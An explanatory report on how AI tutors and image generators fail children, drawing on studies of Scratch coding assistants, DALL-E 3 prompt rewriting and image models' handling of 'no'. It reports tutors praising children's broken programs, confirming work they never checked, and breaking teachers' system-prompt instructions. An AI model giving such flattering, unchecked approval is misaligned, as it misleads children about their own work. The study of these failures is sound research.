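# How generative AI fails children in educational tools: unwanted content, ignored requests and misleading advice

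## How AI tools for children work and three ways they fail

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, speech or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. Children use it through general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and through reading apps, maths tutors and coding sites built on the same kind of model. The outputs sometimes contain things nobody asked for, break a limit set in the request, or give advice that sounds right but is wrong.

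Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. In the United States, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 58% of nine- to twelve-year-olds had used a chatbot. A survey by the same nonprofit later that year found a lower share, just under half of that age group, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Both figures are high given that most of these products require users to be at least 13.

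Researchers know much less about how this use affects learning. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials in English schools, plans three randomised trials on the question for spring and summer 2027, all with secondary pupils.

### One request, step by step

A typical tool has five parts: the child's words, a system prompt, a model, a content filter, and the screen or speaker that delivers the result. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) includes the system prompt of a tool tried in a German school, so readers can follow a request through most of these parts. In the study, 23 pupils aged 9 to 13 used a voice tutor for Scratch, a programming language in which children snap coloured blocks together. The tutor received the child's voice and a live view of the Scratch window. It ran on a December 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash,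 which newer models have since surpassed.

The first task was to make a cartoon cat walk in a square. The usual solution puts the blocks for moving, waiting and turning inside a loop block that repeats four times. In one session, a child who had not nested the blocks properly answered "yes" to the tutor, and the tutor then told the child that the nesting was right.

That "yes" was the prompt, which is whatever the user types or says to an AI tool. It contained almost no information about the program, and the little it did contain was misleading. Speech causes another problem, because the microphone also picks up talk that isn't meant for the tutor. Across the 23 sessions it picked up 89 such utterances, 40 of them remarks to a classmate or the teacher.

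The model receives the system prompt before the child's first message. This prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or teacher, and the child does not see it. Here it cast the model as a friendly computer science teacher, set out the cat task, and gave one instruction: "Support the fifth-grade learner with the Scratch task without revealing the solution." It did not include an instruction to compare the blocks on the screen with the task before praising them. A system prompt can leave out a needed instruction, as this one did, or the model can break an instruction that is there. The second fault is common. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between adult users and chatbots that college teachers had set up with their own written instructions, and found that the chatbots skipped a required step in 53.8% of them.

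The language model then writes its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything it has received so far. This tends to produce fluent, plausible text, but the process doesn't include a check against the child's program unless a developer adds one. Praise is a likely continuation of a "yes", which may explain what happened with the cat, but Jacobs and colleagues could not establish whether the tutor's errors came from the screen images, the children's speech or something else.

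Tools that draw use an image generator, a model that makes a picture from a text description. Sometimes a language model supplies part of that description. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for Chinese primary schools, described in *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses*. The child picks words from a chatbot's answer and passes them to the image generator DALL-E. Details can be added or lost at each step.

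Many products also run a content filter, software separate from the model that blocks prompts or outputs it classes as unsuitable. Filters let some bad material through and block some harmless requests. They also aren't designed to catch mistakes, so a filter wouldn't block a false remark about nested blocks, which contains nothing unsuitable.

An AI tool's answer can be too long for a child to follow. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), 37 American fifth-graders tried helpers built on ChatGPT, and one child found an answer hard to follow "because it gave a six-paragraph response". Clear answers can also be a problem, because they can contain errors that their clarity does nothing to reveal. In the Scratch lessons, 98.4% of the tutor's replies on the task were clear, but only 63.8% were entirely correct.

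### Three kinds of failure

Unwanted content is material in an output that the child did not ask for and that either spoils the task or is unsuitable for a child. One example is portals drawn into a maze.

An ignored constraint is an output that breaks a limit stated in the prompt or the system prompt. The limit may be a word such as "simple", a phrase such as "for a seven-year-old", or a teacher's instruction in an AI tutor's system prompt, such as "do not give the answer".

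Misleading guidance is advice that sounds right but is wrong, incomplete or off the point. The Scratch recordings contain all three kinds. For the down arrow, the tutor recommended the block "point in direction minus 90", which points left. It said that to walk a square the cat "must go straight four times", but left out the turns. When a child asked which block should start the program, the tutor said to click the green flag, which runs a finished program.

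One output can belong to two kinds of failure. If the child's prompt said "no portals", a maze with portals is both unwanted content and an ignored constraint. A tutor that must not reveal the solution, but reveals a wrong one, has both ignored a constraint and misled the pupil. Jacobs and colleagues had a category for that case but found no examples, because no single reply gave away a complete solution, right or wrong, though a pupil might still have pieced one together from several replies.

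The three kinds of failure should be kept separate because different people can spot them. Anyone who can see the child's request can often tell when an output doesn't follow it. Spotting misleading advice requires knowledge of the subject, and spotting unwanted content requires judging what the child wanted.

Some replies are hard to classify under any scheme. In one, the tutor noted that the child had changed the step size to 20, called this a good idea, and asked what happened when the program ran. The researchers coded the reply as factually correct, but the tutor didn't mention that the program still had a fault. A child who hears approval will reasonably assume that things are going well, so the reply also counts as misleading guidance by omission under the definition above.

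### Why a child is in a different position

The children in the Scratch lessons spoke in very short prompts. The median was six words, 29.2% of prompts had three words or fewer, and the most common prompt was "yes". Adults also write short messages, with a median of nine words in Liu and colleagues' conversations, so short prompts alone probably don't explain the tool's trouble.

The bigger difference is probably that children leave out information the tool needs. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier text assistant for Scratch, tried with children aged 7 to 12, that often misunderstood questions such as "Make it bigger?" The child was looking at a character on the screen, but the assistant could not see the screen and so could not tell what "it" was. Beginners also lack the vocabulary to be more exact. The German pupils had had only six programming lessons, and none of their prompts asked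 about a general programming concept. Young children also often indicate that they have understood when they have not, and a voice tutor cannot see the puzzled face that would alert a teacher.

The tool contributed to this. Nearly three quarters of the tutor's replies contained a question, and 90.8% of the children's prompts were responses to something the tutor had said. Only 4.3% were new questions.

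Written prompts are harder still for children who read and type slowly. The pupils in the Chinese art classes struggled to phrase requests for the picture or information they wanted. In response, Wang and colleagues added speech input and ready-made follow-up questions to their tool.

The tutor that Jacobs and colleagues studied missed errors much more often with children than with an adult. Before the lessons, one of the researchers tested it alone on 24 faulty Scratch programs, describing each fault neutrally and then asking where it was. Among replies that concerned an existing error, the tutor missed the error in 15.7% with the adult and 61.5% with the children. Children's phrasing can't explain the whole gap, because the adult had a studio microphone, a quiet room and one inserted fault at a time, and the classroom sessions used a later version of the model. Still, a developer who relied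 on the adult test would have expected only about a quarter of the missed-error rate found in the classroom.

Beginners also have trouble checking an AI tutor's answers. Someone who knows Scratch sees at once that minus 90 degrees points left. A beginner has to run the program and watch the starfish go the wrong way, and even then may suspect their own work before the tutor's. History and reading lessons don't offer a test like this, so a wrong explanation looks the same to a beginner as a right one.

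Children also tend to treat the tool as an authority. Only 35% of those in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* describes children aged 6 to 12 laughing in disbelief when an AI failed visual puzzles that they found easy. Relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants is called overtrust, and a warning does not reliably prevent it. After a video told the Scratch pupils that the tutor's answers were not always correct, 39.1% still trusted them to be.

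### What a failure rate is a rate of

The 61.5% above depends heavily on what the missed errors are divided by. Jacobs and colleagues counted 371 replies in which the tutor missed an error.

| The 371 replies set against | Result |
|---|---|
| 603 replies that concerned an error, real or supposed | 61.5% |
| 1,170 replies about the task | 31.7% |
| 23 sessions, one per child | at least one miss in 22 |

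These three rates serve different purposes, and none is the true one. The first is useful to a teacher who wants to know how far to rely on the tutor when a program is broken. The second describes all the tutor's replies, including the many where there was no error to find. The third is useful to a parent who wants to know whether their own child is likely to run into the problem.

Smaller choices about how to count also change the result. In 48 of the 603 replies, the tutor diagnosed an error that did not exist, and excluding them raises the first figure to 66.8%. If each child's session counts equally, so that talkative children do not dominate, the average falls to 55.2%, with a range from zero to 82.4%. The session at zero had no overlooked errors, but it had 11 false alarms. The 371 replies do not represent 371 separate errors, because the tutor could overlook the same unresolved error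 repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues report that in 16.6% of conversations, chatbots overstepped a boundary their teacher had set. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of the children who use chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK for their age. The similarity may be a coincidence and doesn't show that the two problems are equally common, because the first figure is a share of conversations among adults and the second is a share of children, over however many conversations each has ever had.

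A rate also depends on who decided what counts as a failure. In the Scratch study that was mainly one researcher, who had also taught the classes. A colleague coded four sessions independently and reviewed the rest, but they give no figure for how well the two agreed. Liu and colleagues do give one, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

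Correcting for chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two people each flag 10% of conversations at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both leave the same ones unflagged. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72, which is fair but much less impressive than 95% sounds. The two human annotators of the chatbot conversations reached a kappa of 0.71.

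They then used an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs against written criteria, for most of the labelling. Its agreement with the humans' final labels was 0.85. That check covered 45 conversations, and a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten would appear in only four or five of them, so the judge's reliability on the rarer failures is much less certain.

The Common Sense survey relied on children's own judgments. This is a reasonable way to find out what upset them, but it can miss wrong answers, which a child may never notice. It also picks up cases that adults would not hear about. Of the children who had seen something unsuitable, 33% told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, so a school that counts only what pupils report will miss most cases.

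## A coding assistant for children: advice that missed the question

Cognimates Scratch Copilot, the text assistant that could not tell what a child meant by "Make it bigger?", was a chat window beside a coding page closely modelled on Scratch. Druga and Ko (2025), in *Scratch Copilot*, tried it with 18 children from 11 countries. The chat ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The tool also made pictures, but when one child asked for a simple maze, it produced portals.

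The paper gives the children's ages as 7 to 12, though it quotes one child who was 14. One researcher met each child individually by video call for 40 to 50 minutes. Two children needed a second session after technical problems, so there were 20 recordings. Each child first made something small without AI, such as a character that says hello, then worked on a project for 20 to 30 minutes with the assistant available, and was then interviewed. When a child asked the researcher how to do something, she suggested trying the assistant, and she helped directly if it had failed twice. The study therefore doesn't show how often children would use such a tool on their own.

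The researchers then labelled the transcripts and counted 46 instances of coding help, 33 of help with design and pictures, 12 of project ideas, 12 of help finding things on the page and 8 of encouragement. They also counted 20 instances of "AI Failure", their label for unsuccessful or misleading suggestions, and 9 in which a child chose to work without the AI.

The 46 are instances of help offered, whether or not the help was right, so 46 against 20 shouldn't be read as a score. One child wanted a character to bounce, and the assistant advised turning it by 180 degrees when it touches the edge. Druga and Ko present this as an example of support. The advice is only partly good, because a half turn sends the character straight back the way it came, whatever angle it arrived at, while a ball arriving at an angle would glance off. Scratch has a ready-made block for this, "if on edge, bounce",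 which the quoted answer leaves out.

### Three questions that went wrong

The left side of the Scratch screen has a palette of blocks in coloured categories such as Motion, Looks and Control. The child drags blocks from there into the middle and snaps them into stacks, or scripts. The program runs on a stage at the top right, above a list of sprites, the characters and objects that the scripts control. Each sprite has its own scripts. A script starts when something happens, such as a key press or a click on the green flag, and several can run at once. The blocks only fit together in ways that make grammatical sense, so a child can't make a typing error but can easily build a program that does the wrong thing.

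T., a nine-year-old from Israel, typed "Make it bigger?" The question has several good answers, even for an assistant that can see the character. One block sets the character's size, another changes it by some amount each time it runs, and a number box under the stage changes it without code. The best answer depends on whether the character should grow during the game or start out larger.

A human tutor on the telephone could not have seen the project either, but would have asked what she meant. Druga and Ko list the case as misunderstood intent, though they do not give the assistant's reply, so its inability to see the project may not explain the whole failure.

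W., a seven-year-old American, asked how to make a crab smaller and got nothing useful. The researcher suggested adding "in Scratch" to the question. When a child asked how to make "my character" smaller, the assistant correctly named the "set size" block, so the wording seems to have made the difference. People use the word "character" when talking about Scratch projects, but a crab could just as well be a picture, and the tool also drew pictures. W. had turned to the image generator for his crab because the sprite gallery had none. The model may have interpreted his question as being about the drawing, though this isn't clear from the published account. Sending the model a list of his sprites with the question would have made his meaning much easier to identify.

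In the third case, the advice was correct but incomplete. A seven-year-old in Romania, also identified as T., needed the "hide" block and said, "I don't know where the 'hide' block is." The block is in the Looks category in every project, so the assistant didn't need to see the screen to locate it. The omission more likely came from the length limit in the system prompt, since "use the hide block" is a complete answer for anyone who knows the block palette. In other sessions the assistant did name the category, for instance when a child wanted to change the background.

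*ChatScratch* (2024), a system for children aged 6 to 12, uses a different design that avoids the search. It gives suggestions by block category and, according to Jacobs and colleagues, highlights the category on the screen and puts a template of the blocks into the editor.

### When the assistant was allowed to answer

The system prompt required the model to "keep responses to a single short phrase" and to try asking a question first, so that children could find the answer themselves. For coding questions, the model had to give one tip or ask one guiding question. It had to give the answer if children "ask the same questions more than 2 times".

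The assistant asked guiding questions because, in earlier design sessions with ten children and nine parents, children had preferred an assistant that encouraged them to find solutions on their own. But a guiding question only works if the child already knows part of the answer, as when working out why a loop never stops. It doesn't help much when the child doesn't know where a block is.

Evidence also favours specific hints. Jacobs and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 children aged 7 to 12 debugged six Scratch programs with different kinds of hint. Hints that named the location of the bug led to the most successful repairs, and the children rated the location as the most useful part of a hint. A successful repair isn't the same as learning, and a child who has to search may remember more, but the experiment suggests that withholding the location makes bugs harder to fix.

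The release rule also conflicted with the study's procedure. "More than 2 times" means the third time at the earliest, but the researcher stepped in after two unhelpful responses. A child could therefore ask twice, get a question back each time, and then get help from the researcher just before the assistant was due to give the answer. In some of the recorded failures, the assistant may have been following its system prompt, but the paper gives no breakdown to show how many.

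The rule is fragile even without an adult in the room, because the model has to receive the earlier messages and recognise a reworded question as the same one. When the researcher got W. to rephrase his question about the crab, she may also have restarted the count. Repeating a question is also hard for children who type slowly. The researcher advised T., a seven-year-old in Romania who was apparently the child with the "hide" block, to copy an earlier question and edit it. In *ChatScratch*, a child can click an "unclear" button to get more specific help.

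GPT-4o did not follow the length limit consistently. Its advice about bouncing ran to two sentences, which exceeded the limit but did no harm. So the limit is a plausible but uncertain reason that GPT-4o left out directions to the "hide" block.

The system prompt also asked for replies to be "super friendly and encouraging". After one success the assistant wrote, "Perfect! Now your sprite can move left and right." That was true, but the assistant couldn't see the sprite and had no way to check. In the German voice lessons, similar praise went to programs that were still broken.

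### Did it answer 70% of questions?

Druga and Ko estimate that the assistant successfully answered about 70% of queries. They don't report the total number of queries, but children used the assistant between 3 and 12 times per session. Over 20 sessions, that makes 60 to 240 uses, so 20 failures would be 8% to 33% of them.

The paper equates the remaining 30% with the 20 coded failures. That would mean the children made only about 67 requests in total, or 3.3 per session, which would put almost every session at the bottom of the reported range. The estimate could also have come from adding the 20 failures to the 46 instances of coding help, since 46 is 70% of 66. This may be a coincidence, but if the estimate was made this way, the calculation is faulty, because the 20 failures include pictures and the 46 successes do not.

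The paper also contains three different figures for how often the researcher had to help. One passage puts it at approximately 10 instances. Another ties her interventions to the 20 coded failures, and the same passage has her stepping in two to three times per session, which would be 40 to 60 times in all. Each figure gives a different failure rate, depending on how much the children used the tool:

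| Occasions when the researcher helped | If 60 uses | If 150 uses | If 240 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| 40 to 60 | 67–100% | 27–40% | 17–25% |

The last row fits the 70% estimate best. Two or three interventions would be 30% of roughly seven to ten requests per session, which is well within the range. But that would mean the coding picked up only a third to a half of the failures. The three figures may instead count different things, with the 10 covering only direct help after two failed attempts and the larger figure including small clarifications, though the paper doesn't say so.

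The 70% is best treated as a well-placed observer's impression. The researcher who ran the sessions also transcribed them and coded most of the transcripts, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between coders. It describes the study as exploratory and says that evaluating the prototype was not an aim.

A count like this one also tends to miss errors that nobody notices at the time. Jacobs and colleagues checked each of their voice tutor's replies against the screen recordings and found factually incorrect instructions in 19.7% of replies about the task, and incomplete, redundant or irrelevant guidance in another 18.8%. Their tutor, tasks and children were different, so the two studies can't be ranked against each other. But checking the Cognimates sessions the same way would probably have found more than 20 problems, including the bounce.

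### Turning down an idea and catching a mistake

Nine of the 18 children rejected at least one of the assistant's suggestions. N., aged eight, turned down a timer for his game, saying "No, that's not my idea!" When invited to add up-and-down movement, the 14-year-old answered "Not really" and built something else. K., aged ten, planned to ask for the structure of a loop and write the variables without help. W. dragged suggested blocks to one side and experimented with them before adding them to his project.

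Druga and Ko take this as evidence of strong agency, and they are surely right about creative decisions, such as whether a game should have a timer, which are up to the child making it. But whether a half turn makes a ball bounce properly is a question of fact, and none of the refusals they describe involves a child spotting faulty coding advice. They also write that some children seemed at first to assume that the suggestions were always correct, so a child can be firm about ideas and still trust the instructions too much.

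The paper goes further and argues that failures "often transformed into valuable learning opportunities". In one of its two main examples, a child got a better picture of an elf by adding details to her request. In the other, K. was struggling to position AI-generated sprites, wondered why X=0 put them in the middle, and then thought of a number line.

K. learned something worthwhile, but it is hard to credit the discovery to an AI failure, because the middle of the Scratch stage is X=0 for every sprite, including one the child has drawn by hand. The paper describes what happened next for only one of the three text failures above, the crab, and in that case the researcher supplied a better question.

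The researcher was present throughout. When one child was disappointed with a name the assistant had suggested, she asked what might happen if they tried again, and they did. A child may well learn something from a failure when a patient expert follows it with a prompt, as happens in much ordinary teaching. But pupils in a classroom get far less of this help. Jacobs and colleagues cite secondary teachers who describe a "hands-up problem", in which there are usually many pupils who need help with their programs at once.

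The study cannot show whether the failures themselves helped, because it had no comparison with children whose assistant failed less often and no test taken without the AI. A child who gave up after two bad answers would also have been a useful case, but the researcher's promise of help made this unlikely.

### Sending the child's blocks to the model

Ten of the 18 children wanted the assistant to be able to see their screen. The voice tutor in the German lessons could see the screen but still missed most errors. Only 21.1% of its replies about errors gave the exact location, and 13.6% gave a wrong one.

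*LitterBox+* (Fein, Obermüller and Fraser, 2025) instead sends the program as text. The tool builds on LitterBox, which scans Scratch projects for common mistakes without running them. It translates the child's blocks into scratchblocks, a notation people use to discuss Scratch on internet forums, and attaches the result to the child's question. The child chooses whether the question is about the current sprite or the whole program. If a child asked "Make it bigger?" about the current sprite, the model would also receive that sprite's scripts, so the meaning of "it" would be obvious.

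Text also avoids the overlapping blocks that can appear in screenshots. But it doesn't show what the stage looks like. W. once said of something in his game that "it should be able to fit through the gap", and a list of blocks would probably not be enough to answer that.

Even with this help, the models made up blocks such as "set rotation to", where the real block is "point in direction". When a child uses the LitterBox+ button that asks the model to repair a bug, the software catches many of these errors. It corrects common ones by rule and sends unreadable scripts back to the model up to three times, then discards them if they are still unreadable. Explanations and chat replies don't go through this check, so a beginner could still look for a block that does not exist. The tool shows a warning beside everything the model writes. Its designers had not yet tried it with children.

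They and others did measure how well models handle Scratch code. In *Reasoning About Bugs in Learners' Scratch Programs Using Large Language Models*, Fein, Feldmeier and colleagues (2026) first tested how the format of a program affected repairs. They gave 24 small faulty programs to GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Gemma 3, all of which have newer successors. The models repaired none of the programs in JSON, the format Scratch stores them in. With the whole program in scratchblocks, GPT-4o-mini repaired 20, o4-mini 10 and Gemma 3 6. Adding an example of a similar repair raised GPT-4o-mini's total to 22, and adding three examples raised Gemma 3's to 21.

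The difference probably has to do with the models' training data. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as tutors for middle-school robotics, describes block-based environments as largely absent from training data. Scratchblocks is a partial exception because it appears on the forums. It also keeps the blocks in reading order, while the JSON scatters them and links them by ID.

In the count of 22 out of 24, a repair was successful if LitterBox stopped reporting the original bug. The researchers also tested whether the programs still did everything else they should. Depending on the model and prompt, only 16% to 74% of the repaired programs passed. The researchers suspect that most of the others lost a function because the model wrote a line that their software could not read, and the software turned it into a block that does nothing. A child who pressed "fix" would see the warning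 disappear and might find out later that something else had stopped working.

Both models were better at naming the concept that the programmer had misunderstood than at explaining what the bug did. GPT-4o-mini named the concept correctly in all 24 programs, but correctly described the bug's effect on the screen in only 11 and gave correct steps for making the bug appear in 10. Gemma 3 scored 21, 12 and 13. The prompt already included LitterBox's description of the bug, which contains much of the first answer. The other two tasks require working out what the program does when it runs. In one game, both models wrongly predicted that the player would see no sign that the game had ended. Children's questions are usually about what the program does when it runs, such as why a character does not move.

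Some of the models also accepted false bug reports too often. When Fein and colleagues supplied a correct program and described a bug that was not there, GPT-4o-mini rejected the false report in 13 of 24 cases, and in 15 when asked to reason in steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma 3's count from 1 to 14. The reasoning model o4-mini rejected all 24, although it was much worse at repairs. Beginners often blame the wrong block, so a model that accepts a child's diagnosis could lead the child to change code that works. Two of the researchers judged all the explanations themselves because they thought it unethical to use children as raters when so little was known about the quality of the feedback.

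*ScratchEval* (Si, Han and colleagues, 2026) set newer models a harder task, which was to repair whole Scratch projects. An older benchmark with the same name (2024) tests whether models can understand pictures of Scratch code. Si and colleagues chose 100 public projects with at least five sprites and 15 scripts each, and planted one small bug in every project. The model received the project, its pictures and sounds, and a short bug report. It had one attempt, and a repair counted only if the project then passed every test.

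| Model | Understood the project | Explained the bug fully | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 | 59% | 40% | 23% |

The models were much better at describing a game than at fixing it, so an assistant can talk sensibly about a child's project and then give advice that doesn't work.

One planted bug replaced a "broadcast and wait" block with a plain "broadcast" block. A sprite can send a message with either block, but only "broadcast and wait" makes it pause until the scripts that respond have finished. The right repair is to put the original block back. Many of the models' repairs instead added a short delay, which works only if the other scripts finish in time. A child who ran the game once might see nothing wrong.

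These scores are probably lower than a beginner would get today. The projects were far more complicated than a first maze game, and all three models now have successors. The format may also have lowered the scores, because Si and colleagues supplied the projects in a form derived from Scratch's JSON, and the earlier models repaired nothing when given JSON. But readable code doesn't guarantee good advice. Jacobs and colleagues cite a voice tutor for 14- and 15-year-olds, built on a version of GPT-4o, that received each pupil's current code and error messages as text. Of its 416 pieces of feedback, 28.6% were incorrect.

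The repairs in *ScratchEval* were also larger than they needed to be. The correct repair was usually a change to a single block, but the models' changes differed from it by about four block edits on average. Further training on Scratch projects raised Qwen 3's successful repairs from 23 to 26 out of 100, which could be chance, but it cut the average difference to about two edits. That reduction may matter nearly as much as the success rate for children like K., who told the researcher "I'm the captain", because they have to be able to recognise their own program afterwards.

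## The maze with unwanted portals: image requests that ask for less

A child asked the Cognimates assistant for a picture by typing "generate image of" and a description. The tool sent the request to DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since withdrawn. The child could then download the picture and use it in a game.

G., an eleven-year-old American, asked for a "simple maze", then added "no portals, for kids", and reported that "it worked better!" Druga and Ko also list a maze with unwanted portals among the tool's failures, and say the portals appeared even after the child had tried to make the maze less complex. They don't give the full prompts or say whether all these passages describe G. "Better" may mean that the portals disappeared, or only that there were fewer.

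An unwanted portal is a minor but confusing problem in a game. Players may expect it to take them somewhere, but if it is part of the background picture, it does nothing unless the child programs it.

Other images had different problems. L., a seven-year-old in Jamaica, wanted a Roblox avatar, though the quoted prompt, "Generate image of Roblox", names only the game. The result looked like a character from Minecraft, another game with blocky figures. S., a ten-year-old from Mexico, asked for a Mexican monster, got cartoon dragons, and drew the patterns by hand. A twelve-year-old in Romania found his basketball player "kind of funny and weird".

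C., whose elf improved when she added details, had asked for "full body and no background", so a request to leave something out could apparently succeed. "No background" may be unusually easy, because people often use the phrase for cut-out pictures.

### How a description becomes a picture

Developers train an image generator on a huge number of captioned pictures. In the most common design, called diffusion, they add random noise to each picture and train the model to remove it using the caption. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A second model, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer each step towards pictures like those that had similar captions.

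Training captions mostly name what is in the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI prepared the captions for DALL-E 3. Captions from the web were often useless. The one for a photograph of a bathtub was a scrap of text from a plumbing shop. So OpenAI trained a model to write long descriptions, which made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions. The new caption for the bathtub mentions three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant. It doesn't mention anything that the bathroom lacks, and neither do the other sample captions printed beside it.

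When captions like these include the word "portal", the picture nearly always shows one. A prompt with "no portals" contains that word plus "no", which rarely made a difference in training. This probably explains much of the trouble with "no", although Betker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

"Simple" is also hard because it doesn't name anything to draw. A simple maze might have few dead ends, thick walls or plain colours. A maze with three corridors and a glowing portal is simple in one sense, but a child who wanted an easy background would still be right to complain.

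"Less complex" is harder still, because it compares the new picture with an earlier one. Through OpenAI's service for developers, DALL-E 3 could only make new pictures, not edit old ones. Druga and Ko do not report whether Cognimates sent the earlier request along with the new one. If it didn't, DALL-E 3 had no information about the earlier maze.

### The prompt that DALL-E 3 received

GPT-4 probably rewrote G.'s words before they reached DALL-E 3. Cognimates used OpenAI's developer service. According to OpenAI's developer guide *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt sent through that service, and developers could not switch this off.

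The rewriting compensated for a side effect of the long training captions. A member of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 staff explained in a forum thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, that the model was trained on very detailed prompts "even for simple images" and worked best with them. A child's three-word request had far less detail than those prompts.

*Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's documentation for its DALL-E 3 service, shows a prompt before and after rewriting. The original was "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten version had 86 words and added a setting sun, parks, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Most people would be happy with that picture, but someone who wanted only the skyline would have to explain why the mountain was there.

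Betker and colleagues also print an instruction from their research that told GPT-4 to take short prompts and "make them extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. One of its examples turns a frog playing dominoes into a frog in a jacket and jeans playing against an elderly raccoon in a forest. A model following that example could easily add portals to a maze.

But the study doesn't establish that this happened. The service returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, and Druga and Ko do not report what it contained. If it mentioned portals, GPT-4 added them; otherwise, DALL-E 3 did.

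The style setting could also have contributed. DALL-E 3's default style, "vivid", leaned towards dramatic pictures. OpenAI's guide recommends the other style, "natural", when the model "over-exaggerates or confuses a subject that's supposed to be more simple". Druga and Ko do not say which setting Cognimates used.

Rewriting might also help explain the Roblox character and the Mexican monster. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks, describes a step that rewrote branded objects "in a generic way". A generic version of Roblox would be a blocky game figure, which could easily look like Minecraft. OpenAI also found a general tendency towards a Western point of view, which fits the cartoon dragons. It acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. These are guesses about the children's pictures, and the system card mainly describes ChatGPT, where the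 rewriting may have worked differently.

A post in another forum thread, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, quotes a partial workaround from OpenAI, which was to begin a prompt with a request to test very simple prompts, followed by "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". A child would be unlikely to find this, but a developer could have added it to the start of every child's request.

OpenAI had evidence that rewriting helped. On a standard set of difficult prompts, an AI judge marked 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures as correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with rewritten ones. However, the judge had instructions to ignore objects that the original prompt had not mentioned, so it would have passed a maze with unwanted portals like the one G. complained about. In a separate comparison, human raters saw the rewritten prompt rather than the original, so they would have counted an added portal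 as a success.

The Decoder, an AI news site, reports on a less favourable outside experiment in which researchers at Berkeley gave 1,891 people image tasks. They found that automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

Rewriting may also explain why "no portals" worked. GPT-4 handles "no" much better than an image generator does, and could have turned G.'s second prompt into a description of a plain maze that never mentioned portals. G. added "for kids" at the same time, so that phrase may have made the difference instead. The result could also have been luck, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Testing these explanations would mean sending each version many times and reading the rewritten prompts, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the date DALL-E 3 left the developer service.

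### How often image generators obey "no"

Problems with "no" in image prompts were well documented when DALL-E 3 was current. In a 2024 study by Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, prompts with negation failed more often than prompts about numbers or relations between objects.

Two large tests from late 2026 cover newer models. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, wrote prompts in pairs, such as one with an ambulance on a country road and one without. Software then estimated, from 0 to 1, how clearly the ambulance appeared in each picture. The score is the difference:

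score = presence when requested − presence when excluded

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that drew the ambulance equally clearly both times would score 0.

| Model | Prompt pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2 (small version) | 1,200 | 0.039 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1,200 | 0.024 |
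| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,200 | 0.017 |

These very low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. The checking software often gave different pictures similar marks, which pushes every score towards zero. Midjourney's prompts were also all of the "no" or "not" type, which was the hardest for FLUX.2, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, the three models at the bottom of the range that anyone can download.

Human raters looked at 600 pairs from FLUX.2 and Qwen and could still see what the prompt had excluded in 87.3% of the pictures that should have left it out. The raters often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is high enough that there is little doubt excluded items usually appeared. The raters did not judge pictures from the two best models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini, so there is no comparable figure for them.

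The three downloadable models did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used "no" or "not". Qwen scored 0.051 with opposites and 0.011 with "no" and "not". This suggests asking for what you want instead of naming what you don't, which is easy for a dirty plate but harder for a maze without portals.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested in *NegT2IBench* whether image models can leave out a property instead of an object. They gave eleven downloadable models 4,800 prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and made four pictures from each. The second prompt still required a cup, so a picture of an empty table would fail. Software checked the pictures, and on a sample of 600 its results agreed with the majority of human raters (kappa 0.72).

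The models succeeded 85.0% of the time when the prompt asked for a single colour and 31.3% when it ruled one out. The second result is especially poor because a cup that must not be red can be any other colour. The gap was much smaller for some other properties, such as whether two objects were near or far apart (45.8% and 43.2%).

In 41.5% of the failed requirements across the whole test, the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. In another 15.0%, it showed too many copies of an object. The 15.0% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often a model would draw five ducks when asked for four.

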